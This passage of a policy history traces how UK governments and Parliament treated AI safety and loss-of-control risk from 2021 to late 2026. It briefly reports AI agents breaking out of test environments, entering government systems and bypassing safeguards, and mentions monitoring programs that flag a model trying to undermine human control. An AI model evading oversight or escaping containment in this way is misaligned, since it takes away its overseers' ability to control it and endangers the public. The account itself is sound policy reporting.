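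The government made only a small practical commitment. The Office for AI would co-ordinate an assessment of long-term safety across departments, including how much technical expertise the government had. Ministers gave this work no budget and took no power over any company. But they had not mentioned general AI in their 2018 reply to the Committee, and by 2021 they treated it as something a government should study without first deciding when it would arrive. This is roughly what Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI had asked of MPs in 2016.

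### ChatGPT and the white paper of 2023

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that could explain a contract, write a poem and correct computer code in a single conversation. It did not fit the Committee's description of narrow AI well, but it was not a general AI either, because it made elementary mistakes and could not carry out long projects by itself. Ministers and peers could try it themselves, so they no longer had to rely on expert witnesses to judge whether AI was becoming more general.

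The government set out its proposed policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. A week earlier, the Future of Life Institute, one of the centres' partners in the 2016 submission, had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The government did not propose a pause. It set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. The principles had no legal force, and the government did not plan to create a new regulator.

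Ministers mentioned existential risk from general AI as an example of the unlikely but very damaging risks that a central team should watch, but the rest of the scheme was poorly suited to it. As a House of Lords Library briefing for peers explains, the principles were for regulating the use of AI, not the technology itself. The gap in the Committee's 2018 plan therefore remained, because a laboratory that had not yet sold its system could still fall outside every regulator's sector. In February 2024, officials sensibly advised regulators that it was "vital to be able to intervene" in an AI system's operations and perhaps interrupt them, however safe or autonomous it was, but this advice dealt with products already in use.

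### The Frontier AI Taskforce

Less than a month after the white paper, the government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Covid vaccine taskforce, and at first they wanted it to build British capability as much as to study the dangers.

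In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. He had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing a race towards "God-like AI". By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, using its new term for the most capable general-purpose models, and Hogarth was recruiting researchers to evaluate what such models could do if misused or not properly controlled. The taskforce had money and scientists but no power to compel anyone to hand over a model, so it relied on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which had promised the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, early access for research.

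The sum was large for this field, and several times what Open Philanthropy had given FHI by the end of 2021.

### The Bletchley summit

Sunak met the heads of the three companies in May 2023. Within a week all three had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sceptics suspected that the companies gained from making their products sound powerful. Even so, ministers were now hearing from AI developers a warning they had been able to set aside when it came from philosophers in 2017.

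Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley declaration along with the European Union. They recognised substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and acknowledged that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". FHI had worked on unintended loss of control for years, but none of the Committee's five principles of 2018 clearly covered it.

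Their commitments were much weaker. The governments affirmed that understanding the risks was urgent and promised to co-operate on research, but accepted no limit on what a company or country could build. The leading companies and a smaller group of governments agreed, again voluntarily, that public bodies should help to test new models. The declaration has no rule against the international race that had worried the Cambridge researchers.

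Later summits moved away from the subject. At Seoul in May 2024, Britain signed a further declaration supporting safety research and an international code of conduct for developers. The Paris summit in February 2025 was mainly about inclusion and sustainability, according to the House of Lords Library, and Britain did not sign the final statement.

### The AI Safety Institute

During the Bletchley summit Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute, which took over the work of the taskforce. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities and develop ways to reduce the risks. Two of its teams work on problems that Nick Bostrom and his colleagues would have recognised. One designs safeguards meant to prevent a system from undermining human control even if its aims are wrong, for example by having a second program flag suspicious behaviour for people to examine. The other funds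 research on giving systems the right aims, preferably by methods that do not require a person to check every step.

In February 2025 the new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the name would "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications", and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. By contrast, in 2018 the Committee had written far more about biased algorithms than about superintelligence.

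The institute kept its teams on control and alignment after the renaming, although the new name could have meant a narrower interest in hackers and terrorists. It wrote in its *Frontier AI trends report* of December 2025 that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists.

The institute has never been a regulator. It depends on companies to let it examine their models and can only advise them on what it finds. In January 2025 ministers said they intended to establish it in statute and would consult on a bill.

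### The Lords' doubts and the closure of FHI

On 24 July 2023 the House of Lords debated advanced AI, its risks and possible ways of regulating it, on a motion from Lord Ravensdale, an engineer who belongs to no party. The debate was not binding, but the motion included the risks of advanced systems. In November 2018 peers had been discussing a report that set general AI aside, so anyone who wanted to raise it had to go beyond the text.

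Scepticism about existential risk from AI remained strong. In February 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee, a permanent committee of the Lords, published *Large language models and generative AI*, a report on the technology behind ChatGPT. The committee thought the government had become too concerned with far-off dangers and urged it to focus more on the opportunities and on immediate risks such as cyber-attacks, disinformation and the unpaid use of copyright work. It judged existential risks "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to do so within ten.

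This forecast may still allow for a substantial risk. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80–90%. If the peers used the phrase in that sense, they left open a chance of at least one in ten that a threat to human survival would appear by 2034. They may well have meant something looser. They concluded that such risks must not distract ministers, as several of the AI Committee's witnesses had argued in 2017, but also said the government had a duty to monitor every eventuality.

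The peers were more worried about catastrophes short of extinction. They thought a disaster that killed thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and noted that there were no agreed warning signs for a sudden escalation in what models could do. CFI's researchers had described much the same difficulty in 2017, when they told the AI Committee that nobody could properly measure progress in machine intelligence. Although the peers played down extinction, they recommended mandatory safety tests for the models with the highest risk and impact, which was more compulsion than the government was then prepared to use.

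Oxford University closed FHI on 16 April 2024, six years after the Committee published its report. In their closing statement, the institute's staff blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped the institute from hiring and fundraising since 2020 and then decided not to renew the remaining contracts. They did not cite fading interest in the subject, and by then a government body was recruiting scientists to work on it.

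### The promised law

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, it repeated the commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme. This departed from both the white paper and the Committee's advice, since the law would apply to developers, not only to the hospitals, banks and shops that used their products.

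The bill did not appear. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, said that the government was refining its proposals and would consult the public in due course. In June the *Guardian* reported that ministers had dropped a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. On 3 December Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs that she had in mind action on particular problems, not "a big all-encompassing bill".

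Outside the government, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wanted compulsory testing before release and powers for regulators to intervene. ControlAI, a campaign group supported by more than 100 parliamentarians, wanted to ban the development of superintelligence. The government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how it should respond if people lost control of an AI system. In July 2025 RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect one, that companies prepare ways to contain one quickly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

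### The human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, held hearings on AI from 2025 to 2026. Its chair at the time, Alton (2025), reported in *Joint committee on human rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* that he had quoted warnings about existential threats from Stephen Hawking and the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton's change of view shows how the debate had moved, because the Lords AI Committee had cited him in 2018 for the possibility that the deep-learning revolution was ending.

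Most witnesses had other concerns. On 29 October 2025, according to a UK Parliament transcript, one complained that the promised bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's" and would do little about systems such as ChatGPT. The centres had the opposite problem in 2017, because the Committee concentrated on current products and left future ones aside. The witness's objection was reasonable for anyone working on discrimination or surveillance. It also shows how far the government's stated plans for legislation had moved towards the centres' subject.

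On 17 December the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two Americans, according to its *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school studies how people use AI at work. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is known for arguing that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. In February 2026 the committee heard from regulators, from Meta and Microsoft, and from the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI and none was dedicated to it.

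Extinction played little part in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, which concentrated on equality, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy when a system harms them. The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and objected that large developers could pass liability on to the weaker companies that used their systems. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Alex Sobel MP, who had succeeded Alton as chair, called for new legislation and a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

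In 2018 the Lords AI Committee preferred existing regulators to a new one. The human rights committee later rejected that arrangement because of harms the Lords committee had described, without relying on arguments about superintelligence.

### Answers on superintelligence

On 17 December 2025, the day of Yampolskiy's hearing, Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the government's written answer to a question about the risks of developing superintelligent AI. She said there was considerable debate and uncertainty about general AI and superintelligence, but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". She gave the AI Security Institute the task of building evidence, and named two risks: that AI might help people make chemical and biological weapons, and that people might lose control of autonomous systems.

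The answer was close in tone to the 2021 strategy, and neither contained a new decision. But by 2025 the minister could point to an institute working on both risks.

She could also cite Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who had said in October 2025 that his agency needed to consider the future risk of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was generally an optimist about technology and was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", which witnesses to the Committee had also dismissed, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

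Lord Fairfax of Cameron used McCallum's words in a question for debate on 8 January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he opened by calling the arrival of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". The House of Lords Library's more cautious briefing for the debate explained that people could lose control passively, by trusting or depending on systems too much to supervise them, or actively, if a system worked to undermine them. It reported that experts agreed existing systems could not actively undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, systems would be able to.

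Peers raised superintelligence again on 26 January, and the answer published by Westminster Brief was still that its definition and feasibility were matters of debate.

### The autumn of 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI policy. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers demanded to know what would happen to funding and strategy. Burnham gave Narayan, the minister for AI, a seat in the cabinet.

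By September, AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, were causing problems outside the laboratory. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, summarised recent incidents in which agents had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. Peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, the "kill switch" of Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

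#### A supposed ban on superintelligence

Narayan first responded that a law was unnecessary. At the Labour Party's conference, he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the data centres and energy to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

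The argument does not work. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Tech Policy Press that the minister was overstating the position. A developer that trains a model on other people's work without permission may have to pay them damages but is unlikely to have committed a crime, and it could instead buy a licence or use its own material. A shortage of electricity is not a ban either. Most importantly, a rule about training in Britain does not cover a system trained in California or Hangzhou, and the centres had been concerned about a danger that would cross borders.

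#### The October measures

Narayan (2026) took a different tone on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London. He spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He compared the AI Security Institute to the first factory inspectors of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but these had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. The comparison supports his case for expert institutions, but the institute, unlike the inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

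The same day, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents caused serious harm. They would also explore whether British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify what companies said about their systems. The AI Security Institute's scientists were testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and ministers had spent several weeks negotiating with the laboratories and the American government to keep the institute's access to models before release. The need for these negotiations shows that this access was not guaranteed.

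Narayan was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as water and health care. He wanted to protect against "loss of control risks" as well as attacks, for instance by having operators identify and report near misses. The government proposed an amendment on 19 October.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the detail left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both may be right, because a clause with a modest purpose can be worded broadly. Its power will depend on the regulations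 and on whether companies abroad would obey them.

#### The case for a law

The Commons business committee made the fullest case for legislation on 18 November. It praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that voluntary co-operation did not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety. It listed ten gaps in British policy, including no powers to inspect models or halt their deployment, no agreed limits on acceptable risk, no compulsory reporting of incidents, and no protection for whistleblowers.

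One of the ten concerned the period before a model reaches the market, when a company is training it or using it only internally. The business committee wanted controls and enforceable containment at this stage, which neither the Committee's 2018 scheme nor the 2023 white paper had covered. The stage had become more important because companies were by then using unreleased models to help build the next ones.

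#### The prime minister and the business secretary

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself without human direction in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted other countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He proposed four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should be a force for good that stayed out of the hands of "bad actors". He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The recent budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI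 and for the cyber defences of schools, hospitals and councils.

Like the Bletchley declaration, and unlike the Committee's five principles, the first guardrail clearly covers an unintended loss of control.

Burnham had asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter it had sent him. In the letter, quoted in Self's *Burnham* (2026), director Henry de Zoete and research director Nate Burnikell wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up the work. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them. They knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They warned that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might arrive only after it had begun.

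The last point supports the centres' old argument for starting early, because a government that waits for visible signs of rapid progress may have too little time to act.

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a domestic law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated AI, and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the institute might lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Constantin notes that the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become normal practice.

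Reynolds was right that a British law cannot stop an American or Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous system. But it might still control what companies sell in Britain, as Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, replied. Such a law could protect British patients and power stations from a faulty product, but it would do much less about a system that escaped its makers' control before they sold it. Britain needs other governments to help address that danger, so Burnham's international plan and Byrne's domestic one are not really alternatives.

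If companies let the institute test their models only as long as Britain does not regulate them, ministers can keep that access only by going without the power to stop any danger the tests reveal.

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and was by then an investor in Anthropic, was also a guest on the programme. He said that AI training should pause.

### Compared with the 2018 report

Ministers ignored the Committee's 2018 proposal for a summit on ethical AI, and the summit they held five years later focused instead on the most capable models and their worst effects. It was also more exclusive than the Committee had wanted, and more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and civil liberties groups, protested that it left out the people AI was already affecting. The idea of Britain hosting such talks has lasted better than the Committee's agenda. Burnham planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency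 of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and the business committee was collecting evidence on a global convention.

Every government since 2018 has continued to rely on existing regulators, despite Labour's 2024 promise. In December 2026 Reynolds still described British oversight as sector-based, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). His reasons differed from the Committee's. In 2018 witnesses had argued that AI was too varied for a single law and that most of its uses were already regulated, whereas Reynolds argued that Britain depended on models built in other countries. The Committee had also limited its advice to "at this stage", and by 2026 two parliamentary committees thought that stage had passed.

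Policy on misuse followed the Committee's direction but went much further. The Committee wanted applicants for research grants to consider how others might abuse their results. The government later paid scientists to find out whether finished models could help someone make a biological weapon, and used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Burnham said that attackers appeared to have used AI tools in a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in the autumn of 2026. Mark Briers had told the Committee in 2017 that he expected AI-driven malware in five to ten years. The attack fell within that period, though investigators had not yet established exactly what part AI played.

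The clearest reversal was on general AI. The Committee had found "little to no progress" towards it and thought the real risks were more mundane. By late 2026, the prime minister was treating loss of control as a matter for heads of government. ChatGPT, the warnings from company leaders in 2023 and the escaped agents of 2026 pushed policy in this direction. But ministers had already written about non-aligned general AI in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT appeared, so these events cannot explain the whole change. They mainly changed how urgent the risk seemed and how much money ministers would spend on it.
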